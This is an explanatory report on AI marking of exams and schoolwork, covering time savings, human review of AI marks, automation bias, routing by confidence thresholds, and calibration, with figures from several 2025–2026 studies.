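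AI can save much more time when people check only a few decisions. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes a trial in which the organisers recommended that people make about 10% of the judgements and AI the rest. In one school, a head of department spent an hour and 12 minutes on the writing of 269 pupils, or about 16 seconds per pupil. The organisers said this was enough to validate the AI's decisions, but they had developed the process themselves, and a school assessment needs less proof than a GCSE.

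### Savings that nobody timed

Some of the larger published time savings come from calculations. In *Pensieve Grader*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report an average saving of 65% from their company's marking system, which labels each mark with high, medium or low confidence. They start with the time hand marking would take and subtract the full marking time for every high-confidence mark that is correct. This calculation allows no time for checking those marks, even though 4.6% of high-confidence marks are wrong and an instructor cannot know in advance which ones.

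A 65% saving on this basis implies that about 68% of all marks were high-confidence. If checking a mark took half as long as marking a response, an instructor who checked every high-confidence mark and marked the rest by hand would save about 34% of the marking time. Accepting the high-confidence marks unchecked would save about 68%, but about 3% of all responses would keep a wrong mark.

*Edhivo* calculates a saving of more than eight hours for 200 students by assuming that it takes 5 minutes to mark each student's work by hand and 2.5 minutes to check the AI's marking. Because checking is assumed to take half as long as marking, the saving must be 50% when every mark is checked, before counting any fixed effort. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) compared word counts to estimate that its feedback system was 2.77 times as efficient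 as a human author, because nobody had recorded how long the educators spent writing.

Other studies have relied on markers' impressions. The 12 instructors and teaching assistants who tried the system in *CoGrader* (2025) felt that it reduced their workload, but such impressions are weaker evidence than measured times. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports that about 20 people typically take two and a half days to mark some 350 scripts for one exam, often working more than 12 hours a day. AI might therefore save a lot of time, but the researchers had no detailed record of human marking times to compare with the AI's.

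A trial of ChatGPT for lesson planning provides a better model. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that teachers who used ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the 81.5 minutes spent by those who did not. A panel of experts judged the lesson materials without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT, and found no apparent loss of quality. An exam board could test AI marking the same way, by giving examiners AI help on a random selection of responses, timing them, and having senior examiners re-mark both sets without knowing which was which.

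### Earlier results and richer feedback

AI marking can save many hours without bringing results forward, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose 1,000 examiners each work 10 hours a week on the million responses. Marking by hand would take them 3.3 weeks, and careful review of AI marks would take 2.5. But if 50 senior examiners, also working 10 hours a week each, first had to spend a total of 1,000 hours validating the AI marker on the new questions, that would add two weeks. Candidates would get their results more than a week later than with hand marking, even though the board would save thousands of hours.

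Faster marking can be useful in a classroom even if it saves the teacher no time. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot with 19 American school teachers. One English teacher, who usually took two to three weeks to return written work, said students loved the prospect of getting a grade and comments sooner. The teachers valued the AI's comments more than its scores, which could be inconsistent. On a test worth 10 points, the AI marked some students out of 20.

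AI can also produce feedback that nobody would otherwise have had time to write. Before the education organisation Rocket Learning introduced its AI marking tool, people marked fewer than 5% of its worksheets, according to Tech & Learning's *Lessons From An AI Grading Tool Already Assessing Millions of Students*. Now every worksheet gets a response immediately. This is a large gain for students, but it saves little marking time because most of the worksheets weren't being marked before.

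Feedback is less useful in a GCSE or A level, where candidates mainly need a correct grade. It can also add to the checking. AlGhamdi found that the AI's comments were accurate for 92.8% of the items on which students had lost marks, so about one explanation in 14 was faulty. A board that sent such comments to candidates would have to check them as well as the marks, or accept that some would receive a wrong explanation for a correct mark.

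## When a person reviews every AI mark

In some products, a person already checks every AI mark before it counts. In AssessPrep, a marking system for schools, teachers scan handwritten exam scripts in bulk, and the AI's marks remain suggestions until a teacher approves them, according to Business News This Week's *AssessPrep Uses AI to Reduce Teachers’ Workloads*. Queen Mary University of London's *EduMark AI* describes an "Educator Review" stage in which staff can approve or amend AI feedback before students receive it.

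More exam bodies may soon adopt AI-assisted marking. FE News' *Digital Assessment* reports that in a survey of UK awarding organisations, which issue qualifications, more than 60% called it a priority. But the organisations behind the survey still wanted research on where AI saves effort once human review is counted.

### Two ways to review one response

Suppose our candidate's geography paragraph deserves 5 marks out of 6, but the AI gives it 3. The reviewer's screen shows the paragraph, the mark scheme, the AI's mark and a short explanation.

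A careful reviewer reads the paragraph, decides which level of the mark scheme fits it best and settles on 5 before looking at the AI's mark. They then change the AI's 3 to a 5. A hasty reviewer starts with the AI's explanation, which is that the paragraph doesn't name a place. They skim the paragraph, find no place name and approve the 3.

A reviewer who sees the AI's mark first only has to decide whether it is reasonable, rather than work out what the response deserves. Because trained examiners often differ by a mark, many wrong marks look reasonable.

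Reviewers also need enough time to read each response. At 240 words a minute, reading a 120-word paragraph once takes 30 seconds, before looking at the mark scheme. A reviewer with 15 seconds per response, as in the hasty review of a million responses, could not finish reading the paragraph.

Changing a mark is also more work than approving it. Approval may take one click, while a change means choosing a new mark and perhaps rewriting the AI's comments to fit it. Reviewers who change many marks will fall behind colleagues who change few. If they approve a wrong mark instead, they will probably never hear about it, because most marks are not checked again.

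### Automation bias and anchoring

Two well-known tendencies make it harder for a reviewer to notice a wrong mark. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when checking it oneself would show it to be wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to judge something as closer to a number one has already seen. Anchoring can happen with a colleague's mark as well as an AI's, but automation bias depends on the reviewer believing that the mark came from a machine. Anchoring can affect even a conscientious reviewer who reads every word.

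A simple formula describes the effect of anchoring:

Final mark = own mark + w × (AI mark − own mark)

Here "own mark" is the mark the reviewer would have given without seeing the AI's, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (the reviewer always gives the AI's mark). If the reviewer would have given the geography paragraph 5, the AI gave it 3, and w is 0.5, then the final mark is 4, so the reviewer has corrected the AI's mark only halfway.

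The same arithmetic applies to a systematic error. If an AI marker's bias would make a candidate lose 4 marks over a whole exam and w is 0.5 on average, the candidate still loses 2 marks after full review. In practice, w probably varies, and a reviewer is likely to reject an absurd mark outright.

A stronger pull towards the AI's mark (a larger w) improves the result when that mark is more accurate than the reviewer's own. A board needs reviewers who follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is much harder than being generally trusting or sceptical.

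### An experiment with deliberately wrong marks

The most direct evidence on how teachers handle wrong AI marks comes from Greece. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos recruited 1,339 serving teachers for an online experiment. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a list stating whether each was correct. They also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

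The researchers randomly told teachers that the suggested mark came from either a human colleague or an AI system. They also randomly varied the student's work. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the suggested mark was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the suggested mark was three points too high.

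Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured how far that mark was from the fair one, in either direction, and called this distance the grading fairness gap. A teacher who gave the harsh exercise 7 had a gap of 1, and one who left the mark at 5 had a gap of 3.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
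|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 for work worth 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 for work worth 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was harsh, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 marks, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. Without this adjustment, the difference in averages was 0.20 marks, or about 14%. When the suggested mark was lenient, the label had no detectable effect, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

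The error that remained under both labels was larger than the effect of the label. Teachers who believed that a colleague had given the harsh mark were still an average of 1.38 marks from the fair one, nearly half the original error, even though the list told them which answers were correct. Anchoring may explain much of this. But every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5, so the experiment did not measure how far from the fair mark they would have been without one. Some might have given credit for effort, for example, or disagreed that each answer was worth two marks.

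The AI label had the clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Among teachers who were 51 or older, had no postgraduate degree, taught science or felt less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been zero. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so they are not a sound basis for a board to choose its reviewers, but they are a reason to doubt that familiarity with technology makes someone a better checker.

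### Why harsh marks might survive

After giving their own mark, teachers rated the supposed first marker on five qualities: intent, ability, comprehension, responsibility and fairness. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the label's effect each rating could explain. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the qualities overlap and the researchers analysed each rating separately.

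The researchers think teachers take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Teachers did not trust lenient AI marks as readily.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the AI after choosing a mark, so someone who had left the 5 in place might have rated it highly to justify the decision. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the human's in both versions, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able than the human. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

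If the effect carries over to exams, it would matter most for strong candidates, because the AI markers in the Cambridge study marked the best work too harshly. Reviewers who were reluctant to correct harsh marks would leave many of those candidates with too little credit.

### How far the experiment applies to routine marking

Routine marking differs from the experiment in several ways, some of which could make reviewers miss more errors and others fewer. The list of correct answers made the error in the experiment unusually easy to find. An examiner reviewing the geography paragraph would have no such list, and the AI might be wrong by one mark instead of three. These two differences suggest that reviewers in a real exam would miss more errors.

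The teachers had little at stake, though. They were marking an invented exercise for a survey that typically took about seven minutes, and the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Examiners who knew that a candidate's grade depended on the mark might take more care.

Each teacher also reviewed only one mark, while an exam reviewer might see hundreds in a row, most of them correct. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on the AI or judge more independently. They did not test either possibility, or whether an explanation or a record of the AI's accuracy would have helped.

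The sample was somewhat older and better educated than Greek teachers in general, and the results may not hold in other countries. The experiment also tested only one suggested mark, in the middle of the scale, so it cannot show what happens near a pass mark or with a suggestion of 0 or 10.

### Why busy reviewers check less

A British pilot provides evidence from everyday work, though without the measurements. Jisc, which supports technology in UK colleges and universities, scheduled a trial of AI marking and feedback to run from September 2025 to August 2026. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports that the trial involved 38 institutions using three educational tools, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. A separate strand covered general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Jisc left most decisions to the institutions but required a person to oversee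 any AI marking or feedback.

Staff found it difficult to review every AI mark. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes "unintentional steering", when the AI's feedback influences educators who are supposed to be reviewing it critically. A full, well-written evaluation of a student's essay can make it hard to see the essay differently. The paper also describes minimal checking, in which someone glances at the work and the feedback before clicking "next".

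Jisc saw reasons for minimal checking besides laziness. Institutions had joined the pilot to reduce workload, which makes sense only if staff can trust the AI to some extent. If they have to examine each piece of work closely, Jisc asks, "then what is the purpose of using AI at all?" Tom Moule, who works on the pilot at Jisc, made the same point in Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026), saying that adding more oversight uses up more of the time saved.

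The effort formula leads to the same conclusion. Under full review, checking time is the only large part of the effort that a reviewer can cut, so pressure to save time becomes pressure to check less. Reviewers also learn from experience that close reading rarely changes a mark. If the AI is right on 95% of responses, someone who approves everything without reading will be right 95% of the time. With a better AI marker, a reviewer might find only one error in a hundred responses, which gives them even less reason to read closely.

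The pilot does not show how often steering or minimal checking happened. Jisc relied on group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations, which are good for finding problems but not for measuring them. Neither Jisc's account nor the press coverage mentions staff re-marking work to see what the reviewers had missed.

Moule concluded that AI was a long way from playing a role in summative assessment, where the mark counts towards a qualification. *Formative First* (Moule, 2026) recommends starting with formative work, which helps students improve and does not decide their final marks. A wrong comment on a first draft does less harm than a wrong mark in a final exam, and the student still has time to question it.

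A Jisc report of 3 November 2026 collected the pilot's evidence. Student Voice AI, a company that sells student survey analysis, wrote in *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026) that the strongest uses were limited tasks such as expanding an educator's notes and structuring feedback. In those uses the educator still makes the judgement and the AI helps to write it up, so there is no AI mark to review.

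### When a person with AI does no better than either alone

Full review rests on the assumption that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in a large radiology experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition and sometimes without. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

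The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best possible combination of its estimates with theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them. In practice, AI help moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by about 4%. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could use additional information when it came in a familiar form.

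The average combines two opposite effects. AI help improved the radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition:

Log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI

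Someone who combined the information perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI added to what they already knew. The best-fitting model had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. The radiologists therefore gave the AI much less weight than their own view, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's evidence as entirely new, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

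Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output, taken on its own, should multiply the odds by 8. If all of that evidence is new, the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability should rise to 67%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to about 34%. If the AI is instead responding to a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, its output adds nothing and the probability should stay at 20%. The radiologist still goes to about 34%, which is too high.

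Agarwal and colleagues then calculated that, for most patients, it was best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. For one common lung finding, the most accurate division of cases also saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each radiologist's reading cost. The AI decided many cases in which it was confident, and radiologists took those in which it was not. If the radiologists had correctly combined their own judgment with the AI's estimate, many more patients would have been better off with a radiologist who could see that estimate.

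This is only indirect evidence about exams. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without explanations, and diagnosing a disease differs from choosing a mark on a scale. But an examiner and an AI marker also work from the same evidence, so an examiner could make the same mistake by taking the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. Examiners have less to add than the radiologists, who had the clinical history. They don't know the candidate, and their main extra source may be the original handwriting, if the AI worked from a typed version.

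In both experiments, people moved part of the way towards the AI. The Greek teachers relied too much on the supposed AI, which was always wrong, so too much of its error remained in their marks. The radiologists relied too little on an AI that was usually better than they were, so they gained too little from it.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

One remedy is to hide the AI's output until the reviewer has made a judgement. Jisc reports success with a method it calls dual marking, in which the educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. The educator then comments on both the work and the feedback, and the AI uses these comments to redraft the feedback. Jisc suggests that the educator concentrate on the overall quality of the work and a few striking features, while the AI checks the work against the criteria in detail and writes the feedback.

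This can save time on university essays because markers have to write comments as well as judge the work. If an essay takes 10 minutes to read and judge and another 10 to comment on, AI could save much of the commenting time but none of the reading and judging time. A GCSE response usually needs only a mark. A reviewer who reads the geography paragraph, decides on 5 and then looks at the AI's 3 has done all the work of marking by hand and also has to compare the two marks.

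A board could ask the reviewer for a rougher first judgement, such as the level the paragraph belongs to rather than the exact mark. The reviewer would then look again only if the AI's mark fell in a different level. This would save the time spent choosing between neighbouring marks, but the reviewer would still have to read the whole response, and a one-mark error within the right level would often be missed.

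In one of the radiology experiment's three designs, 35 radiologists assessed each patient without AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses, which is a reason for caution about the benefit of forming a view first. Forming a view first may help more where people rely too heavily on the AI, as the Greek teachers did with harsh marks, but that experiment did not test it. It is a different arrangement when a person and the AI mark fully independently, because nobody reviews the AI's mark unless the two marks disagree.

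Graide looks for patterns linking features of students' work to comments the educator has already made, and suggests those comments for similar work. It does not use a large language model. The reviewer only has to check whether a suggestion matches their own earlier judgement, which is a familiar standard. But if that judgement was too harsh, the system will repeat it and the reviewer may well agree.

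### Planted errors

Exam boards already use seeds to test examiners, and they could test reviewers in a similar way. The board would take responses with definitive marks, attach a wrong AI mark to some of them and mix them into the reviewer's allocation. The share of these errors that the reviewer corrects directly measures how well the review works. Without this test, if a reviewer approves 98% of marks, the board cannot tell whether the AI is very accurate or the reviewer is not reading the responses.

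Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 responses and 50 of them contain planted errors, about the same share as seeds in ordinary marking. If the reviewer corrects 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who catches only 20%. At 1.5 minutes each, the planted responses take 75 minutes to review.

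The planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones. A zero for an excellent answer is easy to spot and would make the review look better than it is. The Greek experiment suggests that the board should plant both harsh and lenient marks, since a test with only lenient ones would have found no effect of the AI label. The board should also include responses that the AI marked correctly, because a reviewer could otherwise score well by changing almost every mark. The software must restore the correct mark on every response with a planted error before the board calculates grades.

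Planted errors can measure reviewers' attention without improving it. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted might read more closely, or they might learn to recognise the planted ones. Neither the Greek experiment nor the Jisc pilot tested this.

### Limits on pace and rewards for accuracy

A board could also stop reviewers from approving marks too quickly. The software might disable the approve button for the first minute, or limit how many responses a person can review in an hour. In the million-response example, where marking a response by hand takes two minutes, a one-minute minimum would limit the saving to 44% after accounting for the fixed effort, compared with 82% for hasty review.

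A minimum review time guarantees only that the response stays on the screen, and a reviewer can spend that time on something else. A fixed minimum is also too long for a one-word answer and too short for an essay. Even reviewers who use the time may not weigh the AI's opinion correctly. The radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient and did no better with AI help than without it.

In two of the three designs, Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether the radiologists had a financial incentive to be accurate. They found no significant difference in the effect of AI help, which suggests that the radiologists' difficulty was not mainly a lack of effort.

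Training might work better if it dealt with the specific mistakes people make. The team that ran the Greek experiment is developing a programme for teachers, and Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough. They need to see how and when their judgement is likely to fail. Planted errors could provide that experience if the board showed reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed.

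### What the AI's reasons can and cannot tell a reviewer

Many AI markers give reasons for their marks, but these may not help a reviewer. Goulas and colleagues recommend clearer explanations, although they did not show the teachers any. In their analysis of harsh marks, the comprehension ratings explained almost none of the AI label's effect. Explanations could even steer reviewers more, as Jisc's participants found with detailed feedback.

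The reasons an AI gives may also not be what produced the mark. An older feature-based system produces any written comment separately from the mark. A large language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If it writes "3 marks" and then an explanation, the explanation comes too late to affect the mark. The model writes the explanation to fit a 3, much as it could write one to fit a 4.

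It is better for the model to write its reasons first, because the mark can then depend on them. But the mark can still depend on anything else in the response. In the Cambridge study, AI marks were related to more features of writing style than human marks were. A model could give the geography paragraph a lower mark partly because of its simple sentences, but mention only the missing place name in its explanation. The reviewer would see a real weakness and have no way of knowing that the sentences had also affected the mark.

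A board can test for this by rewriting the paragraph in more sophisticated sentences with exactly the same geography, then having the AI mark both versions several times to allow for random variation. If the rewritten version consistently gets a higher mark and the AI still mentions only geography when explaining it, the explanations omit something that affected the mark. The board could also tell the AI that the mark is 5 and ask it to explain why. If that explanation is as convincing as the one for 3, a convincing explanation is poor evidence that either mark is right.

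Reasons can still be useful if the reviewer treats them as claims to check. On a points-based question, the AI could highlight the words that earned each mark, and the reviewer could quickly see whether those words meet the mark scheme. This works well for finding marks the AI should not have given, but less well for finding valid points it overlooked, because those are not highlighted. To find them, the reviewer has to read the rest of the response, so highlighting saves the least time on the harsh errors that the Greek teachers were slower to correct.

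## Sending only doubtful responses to people

When examiners review every response, they spend most of their time on marks that were already right. Routing avoids much of this work by keeping the AI's mark where it is probably right and sending only the other responses to examiners. Nobody reads the responses whose AI marks are kept, so how well routing works depends on how well the software identifies doubtful marks.

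### How routing works

The marking software follows the same steps for every response:

1. The AI marker awards a mark.
2. The software estimates its confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that should reflect how likely the mark is to be right.
3. The software compares this number with a threshold that the exam board has chosen.
4. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the AI mark stands. Otherwise, the response goes to an examiner.

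Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the AI gives 3 marks to our candidate's geography paragraph, which deserves 5. If the AI's confidence is 0.7, an examiner marks the paragraph and the candidate probably gets 5. If its confidence is 0.95, the candidate gets 3 and nobody reads the paragraph.

Two quantities describe how well a threshold works:

Coverage = accepted AI marks ÷ all responses

Error rate among accepted marks = wrong accepted marks ÷ accepted marks

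The board first has to decide what counts as a wrong mark. On a six-mark question, where good examiners often differ by a mark, it might count only differences of two or more marks.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both the error rate and the coverage. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), which is about AI systems in general, gives a typical example. Accepting every answer gave 81% accuracy. With a threshold of 0.53, the accepted answers were 95% accurate but made up only 62% of the total.

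### Routing the million responses

In the earlier example, an AI marker gets 50,000 of 1,000,000 marks wrong, and marking everything by hand takes 33,333 hours. Suppose the board sends the least confident 20% of responses to examiners, and these contain 60% of the errors. At two minutes per response, the examiners need 6,667 hours. The 2,000 hours of fixed effort bring the total to 8,667 hours, about 74% less than marking everything by hand. The other 20,000 errors remain among the 800,000 accepted marks, an error rate of 2.5%.

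The table shows what other thresholds might do. The shares of errors are again invented.

| Share sent to examiners | Share of AI errors it contains | Time saved | AI errors left | Error rate among accepted marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 84% | 30,000 | 3.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 74% | 20,000 | 2.5% |
| 40% | 80% | 54% | 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 60% | 90% | 34% | 5,000 | 1.3% |

Hasty review of every mark cut the time by 82% and left 40,000 errors. Sending 10% of responses to examiners saves slightly more time and leaves fewer errors. Careful review left 10,000 errors and cut the time by only 19%, while sending 40% of responses to examiners leaves the same number of errors and cuts the time by 54%.

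This comparison overstates the benefits of routing in two ways. Doubtful responses are likely to be harder than average, so they may take longer to mark. If each took three minutes, sending 20% to examiners would save 64% of the time instead of 74%. The table also leaves out examiners' mistakes. If examiners were wrong on 5% of the responses they received, sending them 20% would add 10,000 wrong marks to the 20,000 AI errors, for a total of 30,000. Sending them 40% would also leave 30,000, but sending 60% would leave 35,000, because examiners would be less accurate than the AI on the additional responses.

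The examiners should also mark these responses without seeing the AI's mark, because anchoring could carry some of the AI's errors into the final marks. Showing them the mark might save a little time, but the software's confidence is lowest for these responses.

### Separate thresholds for right and wrong answers

Schneider and colleagues developed a version of routing in 2022, before large language models were common in marking. They used about 10 million short answers from Classtime, an online classroom quiz tool, each of which a teacher had marked right or wrong. Their system scored how close each answer's meaning was to the teacher's model answer. It marked answers that scored above an upper threshold as right and those below a lower threshold as wrong, and sent the rest to the teacher.

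In one question, the missing word was "sitting". The answer "set" scored 0.46 and "to sit" scored 0.51. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.89, the system would reject "set" and leave "to sit" for the teacher.

Having two thresholds lets the teacher decide how much to tolerate each kind of mistake. A school may be more worried about failing a student who should have passed than about passing one who should have failed. The results show how much coverage this caution costs:

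| Requirement | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted marks |
|---|---|---|
| None: the system marks everything | 100% | 86.5% |
| At least 90% accuracy for answers marked right and 95% for those marked wrong | 62% | 92% |
| At least 98% accuracy for answers marked right, and no correct answer rejected | About 10% | About 98% |

To meet the strictest requirement, 98% accuracy, Schneider and colleagues did not let the system fail anyone. It could only accept answers that were very close to the model answer, and the teacher had to mark the remaining 90% of answers. They chose 98% because they assumed a teaching assistant marking an exam once would be about that accurate.

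The study covered only right-or-wrong marking. Schneider and colleagues expected that a similar system marking on a scale such as 0 to 10 would be off by a point or more quite often, and thought a teacher would then have to check its marks. Newer AI markers are much better at awarding partial credit, but setting them to be more cautious still means they mark fewer responses without a person.

### Calibration

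A board that wants at most 5% of accepted marks to be wrong can rely on a threshold of 0.95 only if the confidence figures are well calibrated, meaning that marks with a confidence of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. In the general study above, a threshold of 0.53 was enough for 95% accuracy, so a threshold of 0.95 would have sent far too many answers to people. With an overconfident system, a threshold of 0.95 would accept too many wrong marks.

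The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group marks with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of marks in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 marks have a confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have a confidence of 0.80 and 65% are right. The error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across all the marks. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, where zero would be perfect.

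To choose which responses to send to people, an AI marker needs to have lower confidence in its wrong marks than in its right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A marker that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which responses people should check. Researchers use the AUC to measure how well confidence separates right marks from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right mark has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

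Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. One common method, temperature scaling, starts from the scores a model gives to each possible mark and divides them by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

Probability of a mark = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all possible marks)

Suppose the model's scores for 2, 1 and 0 marks are 2, 1 and 0. It awards 2 marks, with 67% confidence at T = 1 and 51% at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the mark, so it doesn't make the marking more accurate. When only two marks are possible, the order of the responses by confidence also stays the same, so the least confident 20% are the same responses as before. The benefit is that the board can choose a confidence threshold based on the error rate it will accept.

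Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, used this method on three sets of short answers. The best value of T was 0.34 for data mining, 1.17 for school science and 1.82 for engineering, so a board could not use one value for every subject. A value below 1 raises the model's confidence and a value above 1 lowers it, so the model's confidence had been too low on data mining and too high on the other two. The calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.09 on data mining and from 0.10 to 0.05 on engineering, but barely changed on school science.

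### Ways to estimate confidence

Researchers have tried several sources of confidence for AI marks:

- Self-report: the model states how confident it is, for example on a scale from 1 to 10.
- Token probability: a language model writes in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The software reads off the probability of the mark.
- Repeat marking: the model marks the same response several times, and the software counts how often it gives the same mark.
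- Similar answers: the software checks how consistently people marked other answers with much the same meaning.
- The candidate's other answers: the software checks whether the mark is surprising for a candidate of that standard.

Self-report and token probability need only one run of the model, while repeat marking needs several. Token probability can be misleading when the model writes its reasons before the mark. If it has just written that an answer deserves three marks, the probability of "3" will be close to 1, even if the reasons were poor.

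Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared the first three methods using seven open models and three sets of chemistry and science answers. The models decided whether each answer met a marking criterion. Self-report was the best calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeat marking and 0.235 for token probability. Repeat marking cost five times as much to run as self-report.

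Self-report was still weak at separating right marks from wrong ones. For the larger models, its average AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.64 across the sets of answers. Also, 86% of the confidence figures from self-report and token probability were above 0.8. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues required accepted marks to be 95% accurate, even the best run could accept only 19.5% of all marks.

In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking with one small open model. Repeat marking had the lowest calibration error of the three methods, at 0.029, followed by self-report at 0.051. The two studies are not directly comparable because Cong and colleagues first adjusted each method's figures using answers with known marks, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw figures.

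Cong and colleagues then added information from similar answers. They grouped some human-marked answers by meaning and calculated how mixed the marks were in each group. A group scored 1, the most uncertain value, if half its answers were right, about 0.47 if nine in ten were right, and 0 if all were right. A new answer got the score of the closest group. A statistical model combined this score with the other three measures and the length of the answer.

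The combined measure separated right marks from wrong ones better than any single method. Of all the AI's marks, 70.4% were right. When the least confident 40% were set aside, about 90% of the rest were right. The method needs some human-marked answers, about 450 in this study, but it may suit national exams well because many of the tens of thousands of responses to the same question will be nearly the same.

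### Conflicting evidence on self-reported confidence

The studies disagree on whether a model's own statement of confidence is worth having. Corsi and colleagues asked for one in their study of psychology assignments, on a scale from 0 to 100, and found it useless. Each model gave nearly the same number almost every time:

| Model | Average confidence | Most common answer | Correlation with size of error |
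|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 62 (56% of the time) | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 85 (47%) | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 78 (39%) | 0.11 |

Gemini and GPT made slightly larger errors when they reported higher confidence, whereas a useful confidence score would correlate negatively with error. Confidence scores also weren't comparable between models. A threshold of 75 would have accepted every Gemini mark and almost no Claude marks, although the two models were about equally accurate on the test assignments.

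Self-report worked much better in the physics study. For *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments*, researchers had GPT-5.5 label its confidence in each mark as high, medium or low. The table gives the average difference between AI and official marks, as a percentage of the marks available:

| Exam | High confidence | Medium or low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National olympiad theory exam | 6.0% | 17.0% |
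| Final olympiad selection, theory | 5.3% | 27.1% |
| Final olympiad selection, experiments | 6.9% | 25.6% |
| University quantum mechanics | 9.8% | 28.2% |

The type of work probably explains much of the conflict. A physics answer can have obvious signs of difficulty, such as an illegible line, a missing graph or a method that the mark scheme doesn't mention. In the psychology assignments, the main error was that the models tended to pull marks towards the middle of the scale, and an individual essay would contain no sign of that. The instructions may matter too, since the physics researchers also told the AI to record where in the script it found the evidence for each mark.

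An exam board has to test the AI's self-reported confidence on the board's own questions before relying on it. If the board already has human marks for some of the responses, it can simply check whether the AI's low-confidence marks are wrong more often than its other marks.

### What routing achieved in three trials

*CHiL(L)Grader* is a full routing system built on a small open language model. Raikote and colleagues trained the model on marked answers, adjusted its confidence and set a threshold. They then trained it further on the marks people gave the answers it sent them. They report that it can mark 35% to 65% of answers automatically with a QWK of at least 0.80.

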